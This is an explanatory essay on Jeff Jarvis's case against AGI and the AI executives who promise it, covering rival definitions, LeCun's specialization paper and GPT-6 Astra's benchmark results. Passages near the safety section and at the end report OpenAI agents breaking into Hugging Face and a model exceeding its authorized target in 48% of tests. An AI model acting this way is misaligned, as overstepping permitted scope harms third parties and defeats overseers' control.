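# Jeff Jarvis's case against artificial general intelligence and the AI company leaders who promise it

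## Who Jeff Jarvis is and what AI companies mean by AGI

Jeff Jarvis is an American journalist, blogger and emeritus professor of journalism who has become a loud critic of the people running AI companies. Much of his criticism concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. Researchers and companies have never agreed on an exact definition. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said in its 2018 charter that it exists to build AGI safely. On September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing about a new model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026). Six months earlier, Jarvis had referred to "AGI, or BS for short" on his blog, BuzzMachine.

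### Career and stance on AI

Jarvis came to AI from magazines and newspapers. He created *Entertainment Weekly* and was its founding managing editor, reviewed television for *TV Guide* and *People*, and ran the online arm of the publisher Advance, according to *Jeff Jarvis*, a biography from Stony Brook University, where he is a visiting professor. In 2005 the City University of New York hired him as the first professor at its new graduate school of journalism. He stayed eighteen years and created three master's programs, though his highest degree is a bachelor's in journalism. In a farewell post, Jarvis (2023) called himself "a fake academic". He has no technical credentials in AI, so he mostly relies on researchers who do when his argument depends on how the technology works.

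Two of his six books are directly relevant to the subject. *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2023) is a history of print written with the internet in mind, and *The Web We Weave* (2024) defends the internet against, in the words of its subtitle, "Moguls, Misanthropes, and Moral Panic". He co-hosts two podcasts about AI, *Intelligent Machines* and *AI Inside*. *Announcing ‘Intelligence: AI and Humanity’* (2026) introduces a series of books he edits for Bloomsbury Academic. The series leaves the engineering aside. In its first three titles, Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of algorithms, asks what intelligence is; the media scholar Charlton McIlwain examines whether Black Americans could use AI to their advantage; and Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of AI and English, warns of a flood of machine-made text.

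Jarvis welcomes some uses of AI. In *Gibberish from the machine*, a 2023 essay for the German magazine *Stern*, he listed the AI tools he used every day, including Google's translation and maps, and recommended NotebookLM, a Google program that summarizes and organizes a writer's research. He hoped AI would help people who find writing intimidating to tell their own stories. When he suggested this to his students, they objected that such people would lose their own voice and sound like those who had always had the power to publish. Jarvis described the objection in a 2023 interview for the World Economic Forum's podcast and said he did not know how to settle it.

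His most public defence of AI came in January 2024, before a US Senate subcommittee. The other witnesses, who were lobbyists for the press and broadcasters and the head of a magazine company, wanted AI developers to pay for the articles that go into their models. Jarvis (2024), in *Testimony of Jeff Jarvis before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee*, argued that AI should have the same "right to read" and "right to learn" that journalists have. He pointed out that reporters have always taken facts from one another without paying, and that an act of 1792 let newspapers exchange copies for free to reprint each other's stories. He added that he was "delighted" to find his own books in a data set that developers had used to train language models.

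Critics replied that a program cannot have rights. Jarvis agreed, and later admitted that he had used a metaphor because claiming a right to read for Google or Meta would have opened "a whole can of PR worms". He had taken the AI companies' side on a question worth a great deal of money to them. He says that no technology company has ever paid him, although Google supported the journalism center he directed at the university.

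He has also spent years telling other journalists that they are too frightened of technology. In the *Stern* essay, he places press coverage of the internet and AI in a long line of moral panics (public alarm out of proportion to the danger) over movies, comic books, rock lyrics and video games. He argues that the press has a motive for this alarm, because publishers see the internet and AI as competitors and writers lose their special status when a machine can produce fluent prose in seconds. Jarvis now asks whether AI companies also gain from the alarm.

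### The comparison with print

Jarvis's doubts about confident forecasts come largely from his history of print. The "parenthesis" in his book's title is the roughly five centuries in which print dominated public communication. Communication was more fluid and conversational before that period, and may be again after it.

Jarvis compares the internet's development with the history of print. Johannes Gutenberg printed his Bible in about 1454, and for the next fifty years printers mostly imitated scribes. Around 1500 the book took on its modern form, with title pages and page numbers. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper arrived about a century later. Copyright law, which Jarvis regards as the first business model for print, dates from 1710, and steam presses from the 1800s. When Jarvis wrote in 2023, the commercial web browser was between a quarter and a third of a century old, so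 by his reckoning it was "only 1480 in Gutenberg years". He counts from the browser because he sees AI and the internet as one continuous change.

Jarvis, speaking to the World Economic Forum's interviewer, compared people who announce where AI is heading to delegates at an imaginary conference on the future of print in 1480. Books then still resembled manuscripts, and nothing the delegates could see would have suggested Cervantes or the daily paper.

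The interviewer asked whether things might move faster this time. Jarvis conceded that this was probably where his argument was "most vulnerable", but maintained that the change only looks fast, that it has barely begun, and that nobody knows how far it will go. He found that frightening but also comforting, because it leaves society time to adapt.

The comparison is weaker than it first appears. By Jarvis's own account, the printing press hardly changed between Gutenberg and the age of steam, while people took centuries to find uses for it and build institutions around it. AI, however, keeps changing. The chatbots of 2023 mainly produced text, whereas OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model that Brockman was presenting, operates browsers, spreadsheets and desktop programs much as an office worker would. The history of print may therefore be a fair guide to how slowly law, publishing and habits adjust,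 but a poor one to how quickly the technology improves. A delegate in 1480 also had no grounds for either predicting the newspaper or ruling it out, so the analogy supports suspending judgment about AGI, a much milder position than calling it BS.

### Language models as word predictors

The AI in this dispute is mostly large language models. Developers train these systems on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to follow instructions and do tasks. In the 2023 *Stern* essay, Jarvis wrote that a model maps the relationships among billions of words and turns them into numbers that a computer can calculate with. He argued that it doesn't understand the words, has "no conception of truth", and only predicts the next likely word.

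His example was Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT for precedents to support a client's claim that an airline's snack cart had injured his knee. ChatGPT invented more than half a dozen. When Schwartz asked whether the cases were real, it said they were, and he sent them to the court. Jarvis, who sat in on the hearing, objected to the lawyers' complaint that the technology had lied, arguing that a program with no conception of truth cannot lie. He blamed Schwartz for not checking. A few months later he told the Senate that it was "irresponsible" to use language models where facts matter.

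This accurately describes the first stage of training but leaves out the later stages, and the claim depends heavily on the word "only". In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives the usual reply that next-word prediction is a peculiar task, because a system has to acquire grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world to do it well across all kinds of text. On this view, a model's abilities are not determined by the task it was trained on. Jarvis was not entirely consistent on this point. In the same year he told the World Economic Forum's interviewer that AI could "now finally understand us when we speak to it", though he may just have meant that people can now give computers orders in plain language.

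### How the meaning of AGI shifted

Researchers were pursuing general machine intelligence decades before the term AGI became popular. In 1947 Alan Turing proposed computing machines with general abilities, and in 1955 John McCarthy launched the Dartmouth summer project to study how machines might simulate human intelligence. The programs that worked over the following decades were narrow. A backgammon program, for example, could play only backgammon. Jasmine Sun's history of the term, *agi (disambiguation)*, traces its popularity to 2002 and to two researchers, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Goertzel needed a title for a book and a name to rally a small community around. He told Musser that in the 1990s people took anyone who talked of building real thinking machines for "a nutcase".

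Under Goertzel's demanding definition, an AGI would have a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control, solve many kinds of complex problems, and learn to solve problems that nobody knew about when it was built. By 2008 Legg and Marcus Hutter had dropped self-understanding and self-control and defined intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Nils Nilsson, an AI pioneer, preferred to measure progress toward human-level AI by the share of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. Sun sees these definitions drifting toward whatever people can measure and sell. The researcher François Chollet, however, still defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, and he tests AI models on kinds of visual puzzles absent from their training.

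Because AGI has so many meanings, people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether AGI has arrived. Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that it had, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet first.

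### The companies' definitions

The leading laboratories do not agree on a definition either. OpenAI's charter has the best-known one, but the company has also used a looser one in *Our vision for the future of AGI*. The table follows Sun's account for Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

| Company | Definition or preferred term | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Paid work, done with little supervision |
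| OpenAI, website in 2024 | "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" | Intelligence, with no yardstick given |
| Google DeepMind, "Levels of AGI" paper | A scale of human skill for narrow and general systems; most current uses of "AGI" match its "Competent" tier | Range and quality of performance; autonomy not required |
| Anthropic | Avoids "AGI" in favor of "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" | Expert work in technical fields |

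Because the definitions differ, a system that performs well on a wide range of tasks but needs a person to direct every step could count as AGI on DeepMind's scale and fail the test in OpenAI's charter. The charter leaves a lot open, including whether physical labor counts as work and which humans the machine has to outperform. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was more exact. According to press reports that Sun cites, it defined AGI as systems capable of earning $100 billion in profits. That profit threshold no longer applies, and Brockman now calls AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). OpenAI's April 2026 statement of principles puts less stress on AGI than the charter did, as heise online reported in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

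Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dislikes the term AGI because it sounds "religious" and like science fiction, which is close to Jarvis's complaint. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that current AI was "nowhere near" human-level AGI, Fortune (2026) reported. Brockman's welcome to the AGI era came less than eight months later. The models had improved by then, but the two men were probably using different standards. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, found definitions "all over the map", from matching human intelligence to creating a new form of superintelligent life.

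Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularize the idea, treats human-level AI as a milestone on the way there. Agüera y Arcas points out that generality and level of ability are separate: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. In everyday use, though, many people who say AGI now mean superintelligence.

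Jarvis is one of them. He describes AGI as the dream of surpassing human intelligence "in every way", which is a far more demanding goal than outperforming people at most paid work. An argument against the first goal may not apply to the second.

Jarvis makes three claims. First, following a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and three colleagues, he argues that "general" intelligence is a mistaken goal because human intelligence is itself specialized. Second, in a September 2026 essay that Downes (2026) quotes in *They're Covering the Wrong AI Story*, he says that talk of superhuman machines serves the "self-serving heads" of AI companies and that a credulous press repeats it. Third, he argues that those who promise AGI and those who fear it share one ideology. Jarvis (2026) counts both among the "AI cultists" in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us*, and his September essay labels their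 overlapping philosophies TESCREAL, an acronym from other critics.

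## Is "general intelligence" a coherent goal?

Jarvis set out his objection to the idea of general intelligence in *Rethinking intelligence*, a short blog post from March 2026 that mostly praises someone else's paper. He wrote that the paper "perfectly expresses" his complaints about AGI. Its best-known author is Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and recently left Meta to found AMI Labs.

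Jarvis objects that human intelligence isn't general, since each of us is good at some things and incompetent at others. He would rather developers put scarce resources into specialized systems.

Jarvis's argument differs somewhat from the paper's. He is talking about differences between people, such as one being able to fix a sink when another can't. LeCun and his co-authors make the stranger claim that all humans together, including the best plumbers and mathematicians, can do only a small fraction of possible tasks. Jarvis's version is easier to accept but is a weaker objection to AGI, because people who have learned different things may still share a general ability to learn.

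### The case against the term

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) sort definitions of AGI in two ways. Some definitions require a system to do tasks straight away, while others require only that it can learn them. The definitions also differ in whether they cover any task at all or only important human tasks. They then assess whether each definition is achievable, internally consistent and measurable, and conclude that none on their list meets all three criteria.

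Legg and Hutter's definition, "wide range of environments", is unachievable because they meant every environment a computer could simulate. Demis Hassabis's version, "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do", is inconsistent because a definition limited to human tasks isn't general. The wording of OpenAI's charter appears twice under different attributions, and fails once for inconsistency and once because the list of tasks to measure keeps growing.

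The charge of inconsistency is mostly about the word "general". If OpenAI renamed its goal "very useful intelligence", the charge would disappear and the company could carry on as before. The paper anticipates this reply and argues that a bad name sends a whole field in the wrong direction, for example by encouraging researchers to pursue the far too limited goal of copying humans.

They start with evolution, which shaped people to survive in the physical world. Walking feels easier to people than chess, but computers mastered chess long before robots could walk well, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, loses to programs that aren't especially difficult to write. The authors conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that people overlook this because they can't see their own blind spots.

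### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

The mathematical part of the case is the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns what a learner can achieve without making assumptions. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner has seen it turn 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and must predict what it turns 0 into.

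The rule that leaves every number unchanged fits the three observations and gives 0, which most people would guess. The formula x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) also fits them, but it turns 0 into 9 (counting on a 19-hour clock, where 19 is 0 again). Altogether, 19¹⁶ rules fit, about 288 quintillion, and 19¹⁵ of them give each possible answer. If every rule is equally likely, each answer still has a 1 in 19 chance, as it did before the learner saw anything. A learner that does well on simple rules must therefore do badly on others, and all learners perform the same on average across every rule.

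So any successful learner needs a bias toward some rules over others. It can't get its first bias from experience, because learning which bias succeeds is another learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that this rules out a system that is best at every conceivable task. But almost all the rules in the count are random lists that nobody would want to learn. Goldblum and colleagues point out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) that real data sets are highly compressible, meaning a much shorter description can reproduce them, while nearly all the data the theorem assumes are not. They also found that GPT models favor simple patterns even before training. A learner with that bias can work across many fields, but it fails on random noise.

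Ebtekar and colleagues go further, showing that an idealized learner that favors short programs can compete with every learner a computer could run. But it is at a large disadvantage against a specialist that uses background knowledge of its task, which is a point in LeCun's favor. No actual computer could run the idealized learner, either. Hutter also has a stake in the debate, since he is a Google DeepMind researcher and co-wrote one of the definitions that LeCun's group rejects.

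The theorem does mean that anyone who talks about general learning has to say which tasks they mean. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) states formally that general learning is well defined once someone specifies a range of tasks, but is then no longer universal. "Most economically valuable work" specifies a range, if only roughly. The theorem doesn't limit how wide that range can be, so it doesn't support the conclusion that AI should specialize in one skill or another.

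Jarvis quotes a different argument, based on finite energy. If a developer divides a fixed amount of energy among more and more tasks, each task's share falls toward zero. Goldfeder and colleagues present this argument as a restatement of the same theorem, but the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy.

That follows if the tasks never run out and learning one never helps with another. But the list of human tasks is finite, though long, and the tasks overlap. Someone who has learned algebra, for example, has a head start in physics. The paper acknowledges that training on related tasks together can improve performance. It also cites cases of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a network's capacity and its performance drops. Only experiments can settle which effect is larger.

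They also count a model as specialized if it sends different queries to different subsets of its parameters. By that standard, a single model that does everything could be a set of specialists, and "embrace specialization" would rule out very little.

### Hassabis's reply

In December 2025, three months before Jarvis also used the term "BS", LeCun called general intelligence "complete BS" on a podcast. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, as reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

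Universal intelligence means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis uses "general intelligence" to mean an architecture that could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepts that any finite system must specialize to some degree in what it learns, but he holds that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, which are mathematical models of a computer that can run any program.

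Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited memory, time and attention. This is a good answer, and the Turing-machine argument has another problem. It would also make an ordinary laptop generally intelligent, which nobody believes, because a laptop with unlimited memory could run any program.

Hassabis's other point is harder to dismiss. LeCun says humans "suck" at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough moves. Hassabis finds it amazing that humans invented chess at all, along with science and the 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. People may well manage only a tiny fraction of conceivable tasks and still be able to learn most of the ones they care about, which are the tasks the companies' definitions are about.

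### Superhuman adaptable intelligence and the safety argument

The paper proposes replacing AGI with a goal that Jarvis's post doesn't mention, superhuman adaptable intelligence. This means AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. The measure would be how fast a system learns new skills. The paper favors building such AI with "world models", which predict how a situation will change so that a system can plan, and with training on raw, unlabeled data.

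This is an odd paper for Jarvis to endorse so completely. He calls the ambition to surpass humans hubristic, while its authors complain that human-level AI is too modest a target. LeCun himself thinks human-level machine intelligence is possible and desirable, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*. He rejects the name and the belief that language models alone will achieve it.

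The replacement also has trouble meeting the authors' own criteria. Measuring how fast a system learns requires choosing tasks for it to learn, and the authors admit they haven't defined the "utility" that decides which tasks count. They fault OpenAI's charter for a similar problem.

Jarvis also reports a safety argument from LeCun that isn't in the paper, which is that specialization lets a system's creators limit its function, and so its power. For example, a program that only predicts protein shapes can't empty a bank account. Jarvis writes that even intelligent machines are "still machines with plugs to pull". In *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, published in October 2025, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, similarly urged companies to build narrow tools for particular problems. He cited the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio's warning that more autonomous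 general systems may not serve human interests.

The argument works for narrow tools but not for superhuman adaptable intelligence, which by definition could learn to do almost anything useful. Developers can also limit a model without specializing all of it. Anthropic, for example, held back the abilities in its broad Claude Mythos 5.2 model that most directly speed up AI development, according to *Alan's ASI indicators (first 50)*, a commentator's running list.

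Shutting down a system also requires someone to notice in time that it is misbehaving. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permitted scope. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Both are broad models, so breadth alone doesn't explain the difference.

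Narrow systems can be dangerous too. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues describe AI systems that could design pandemic pathogens or run complex cyberattacks, and they note that some could arrive before AGI.

### An attempt to measure AGI

That October 2025 paper was mainly an attempt to settle what AGI means. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors, including Bengio and Marcus, defined it as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To make this definition testable, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from over a century of test results.

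The 2025 paper "A Definition of AGI" scores AI models on ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, reasoning, vision and working memory, each worth 10% of the total. It measures each ability with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and raised the reasoning score from zero to 7 out of 10. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

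Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition as "unnecessarily narrow" and not truly general. It does better on their other two tests, since educated adults exist and anyone can give a model the tasks. The definition deliberately excludes economic value, because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent. It also excludes physical skill.

The paper weights the ten scores equally but acknowledges that others could reasonably choose different weights. A system could score 90% overall and still have no lasting memory, so the paper recommends publishing all ten scores along with the total. Marcus added that companies can game the underlying benchmarks. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more general objection that a bad measure of a concept, such as counting smiles to measure happiness, can be worse than none. That warning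 is fair for the single percentage but applies less to the list of ten scores, which shows what a model can't do.

### Judging GPT-6 Astra by three standards

GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted OpenAI's talk of an "AGI era", gets different verdicts depending on the standard.

| Standard | Evidence on Astra | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | 41.4% on AutomationBench, 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 | Not shown |
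| Hendrycks definition | No score from the authors; lessons don't outlast a session | Very probably not AGI |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 62.7% | Falls short |
| ARC-AGI-3, with OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% | Passes the test |

The first row uses OpenAI's own figures, which the AGI Society collected in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). They come from tests of practical computer work and don't directly compare Astra with paid workers across the economy. The charter also requires a high degree of autonomy. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese analysis, estimates that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%, and an employer would usually want better than 80%. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, concluded in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026) that the public evidence doesn't yet show that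 Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website in August 2026. Astra probably does much better than either, but memory remains a problem. The consultancy Forrester observed in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Astra's learning "dies with the run". If graders again gave zero for memory storage, Astra could score at most 90%.

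ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system learns something new. François Chollet's ARC Prize organization gives a model simple turn-based games without instructions, and the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The second also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed for its models. In the second setup, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

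The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% therefore depends heavily on how the model keeps track of earlier work. OpenAI can reasonably say that a person doesn't forget every thought between moves, and it is also reasonable for ARC Prize to expect a future AGI to succeed in the plain setup. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any human skill as efficiently as a human. It doesn't claim that Astra qualifies, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, which everyday life often lacks. Even so, progress was fast. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

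Forrester declared that AGI had arrived. Its first stage of AGI requires only effective work within a specific domain under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of the charter's "highly autonomous".

These disagreements show that AGI is ill-defined, since people use the term for different things. LeCun's claim that the concept "makes absolutely no sense" is much stronger. If the concept were meaningless, no evidence could count for or against a claim to have built AGI, but some evidence plainly could. A system that did most paid jobs better than people and without supervision would meet the charter's definition, whatever philosophers thought of the word "general". Jarvis has good reason to distrust anyone who announces AGI without saying which definition they mean, but that doesn't make the goal itself BS.

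### Specialists and generalists in 2026

Goldfeder and colleagues make the testable prediction that an AI that both predicts protein structures and folds laundry won't beat specialized systems at either task. Their main example is AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that transformed protein structure prediction by concentrating on that one problem.

In mathematics, however, general-purpose models have since produced strong results. Astra, which also fills in tax forms and builds spreadsheets, scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems. At launch, OpenAI also described it as state-of-the-art in science, software engineering and computer use. Astra only helped to formalize and verify OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which a stronger internal model found. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem, and also finished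 the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

This evidence shows that breadth no longer prevents expert performance, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding where to spend a limited budget. It does not show that a generalist beats the best possible specialist.

The paper also argues that language models are brittle on long tasks because errors compound. If a model has a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each step, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Huxiu's figures for Astra, which allow a rough check, are an 80% success rate at 70 minutes and 50% at 12 hours. If failures came at a steady rate, the 70-minute figure would imply about 10% at 12 hours. Reliability still falls on longer tasks, but much more slowly than the formula predicts, possibly because models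 can catch and correct some of their own mistakes.

But Astra's performance remains uneven. Astra, which nearly cleared FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well it operates a computer, and only 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to figures the AGI Society collected. These scores count against calling Astra general if "general" means "equally good at everything", but they don't show that a specialist would have done better.

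LeCun's best remaining evidence comes from robots. He said in December 2025 that they still can't do what any cat can do, and success at mathematics doesn't rebut that. He blames training on text and wants machines to learn how the physical world works from sensory data such as video. But a robot that could hunt, climb, find its way home and cope with an unfamiliar house, as a cat can, would be more general than today's robots. LeCun's example is therefore a better argument for changing how AI learns than for making it specialize.

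## Are AGI claims a sales pitch? OpenAI's mission, Sam Altman and other company leaders

In September 2026 Jarvis published an essay on Medium called "They're Covering the Wrong AI Story". He argued that reporters were writing about the dangers of AI when the real story was what the very rich people running AI companies believe. Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, quotes a passage in which Jarvis complains that news media "lap up the AI overlords' claims of suprahuman power" and treat the "self-serving heads" of these companies as experts and even intellectuals. Jarvis says many of these leaders left college early, and that this is why their manifestos sound like the work of "freeze-dried sophomores". Downes called the essay overstated, crude and too long, "but it's not wrong".

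The jibe about college is the weakest part of Jarvis's argument. It fits Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who dropped out of both Harvard and MIT. But Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei have doctorates, and Jarvis's own highest degree is a bachelor's. He makes a stronger point when he says that company heads profit from grand claims and that the press repeats them.

### What the leaders have claimed

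Under its 2018 charter, OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has talked about AGI in different ways. In November 2023 he told the *Financial Times* that ChatGPT and the company's other offerings were just channels to its one real product, "magic intelligence in the sky". In January 2025 he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI". That August, the month OpenAI released GPT-5, he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", because people define it differently.

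That last remark doesn't fit well with the view that the word "AGI" is purely a sales device. But GPT-5 had disappointed many users, which would give an executive reason to play down the goal.

A year later people at OpenAI were using the term "AGI" freely again. *OpenAI's Joshua Achiam* (Achiam and Jaffee, 2026), a conversation with the company's chief futurist that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz posted in August 2026, discusses the possibility that society had already entered an AGI era without fully noticing. A month later Brockman suggested that future observers might pick GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched that day, as the model that marked AGI's arrival. He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, according to a report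 that Siegler quotes. He was less guarded in a separate interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

Within days Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, and that 400,000 more were coming. Huang had already declared AGI once that year. The AGI Society noted that neither he nor Brockman had given a definition, a test or a threshold. Huang's statement fits Jarvis's description best of all these, because he sells the hardware and didn't define AGI.

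### Jarvis on OpenAI's founders

Jarvis had noticed the missing definitions a year earlier, when he and his podcast co-hosts interviewed Karen Hao. Her book *Empire of AI* is a critical history of OpenAI, and she had spent three days inside the company in 2019. In TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 835 Transcript* (2025), Hao recalls asking Brockman why OpenAI was spending billions of dollars to build AGI. She didn't think his answer addressed the question, so she asked him to rephrase it. He paused for about ten seconds, until Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, took over.

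Jarvis found Hao's account of those interviews telling because, he said, OpenAI's leaders had used "highfalutin terms" and couldn't define them. He asked her whether AGI was a "vessel" for people's own views, and she thought it had become one. She said people generally agreed that AGI meant human-level intelligence in a machine, but not on what human intelligence is, and rival camps inside OpenAI fought to steer the company toward their own version of AGI. When Jarvis asked about Altman, Hao called him a politician who is very good at persuading people to contribute money or talent and who tells different people different things.

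One of Jarvis's remarks is hard to reconcile with his later writing. He wondered whether the founders had simply lacked media training in 2019, but concluded, "I think they really were confused about what they were doing together." People who are confused about their own goal aren't running a calculated pitch. By November 2026, though, Jarvis was writing of AI insiders that "their intent is to confuse public discourse". Both claims could be true of different people, or of the same people seven years apart, but he hasn't shown how the confusion turned into a strategy.

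### Hanna and Bender's argument

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender give the most developed account of how talk of AGI works as a sales pitch. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that the term "AI" once inspired awe, that marketers overused it until it lost that effect, and that "AGI" now inspires awe in its place. This awe makes it easier to believe that a program good at predicting words can also do important social and economic work.

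They give several examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, suggested that AI could solve homelessness and traffic. Hassabis suggested that AI scientists could help eliminate all disease within five to ten years. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, said people shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI would solve climate change. Schmidt's example shows the mechanism most clearly, because he excused current emissions by promising a benefit that nobody has yet delivered.

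Hanna and Bender also call AGI "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". The investor Marc Andreessen has predicted that AI will "crash wages" while making consumer goods almost free. Altman has suggested "universal basic compute", under which everyone would own a small share of access to a powerful AI system. Hanna and Bender doubt that a share of a supercomputer would meet anyone's needs. They also argue that promises of AGI help win public support for big projects and hold off regulation. Their examples are Stargate, the data center venture that Altman and others announced with President Trump in January 2025, and a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the House of Representatives passed that year.

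This argument goes well beyond Jarvis's complaint about self-serving executives and a credulous press. It concerns wages, public spending and accountability, and it depends on the technology being much less capable than its sellers say. Jarvis, by contrast, welcomes many uses of AI.

Some of Hanna and Bender's doubts about the technology are less convincing now. They list "doing science autonomously" among the inflated promises, but about fifteen months later OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by one of its models, to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Their doubts about homelessness remain more convincing, since it depends heavily on housing costs and on what voters will pay for. Their political claim needs more evidence, because they don't separate the influence of AGI promises on the House from that of ordinary lobbying, and the Senate struck out the ban by 99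 votes to 1.

### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contract

Hanna and Bender point out that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed on a much more exact measure of AGI than any OpenAI gave the public. The companies did so because declaring AGI would have had legal consequences.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology. Those rights covered only what OpenAI built before AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. Declaring AGI would have shut Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest backer, out of OpenAI's most valuable systems. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to make that difficult. The leaked threshold for AGI, $100 billion in profit, protected Microsoft from an early declaration.

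In October 2025 the two companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. By September 2026, according to Brockman, AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract.

So Brockman risked much less by welcoming reporters to the AGI era than he would have a few years earlier. Under the old terms, Microsoft would have had strong reason to fight a loose declaration of AGI. Siegler, who thinks AGI has become a marketing term, sees no downside for OpenAI in now using it as one. Brockman may still be sincere, but the lower risk makes his words weaker evidence of what he believes.

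### How the press handles the claims

The technology writer Karl Bode made a similar complaint about journalists the same month. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the industry had "convinced the press to hyperventilate", and that reporters had spent weeks telling the public that software had reached human-level awareness and was about to kill everyone. Some of the alarm did have a basis in events, though. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that July, which was newsworthy regardless of what executives said.

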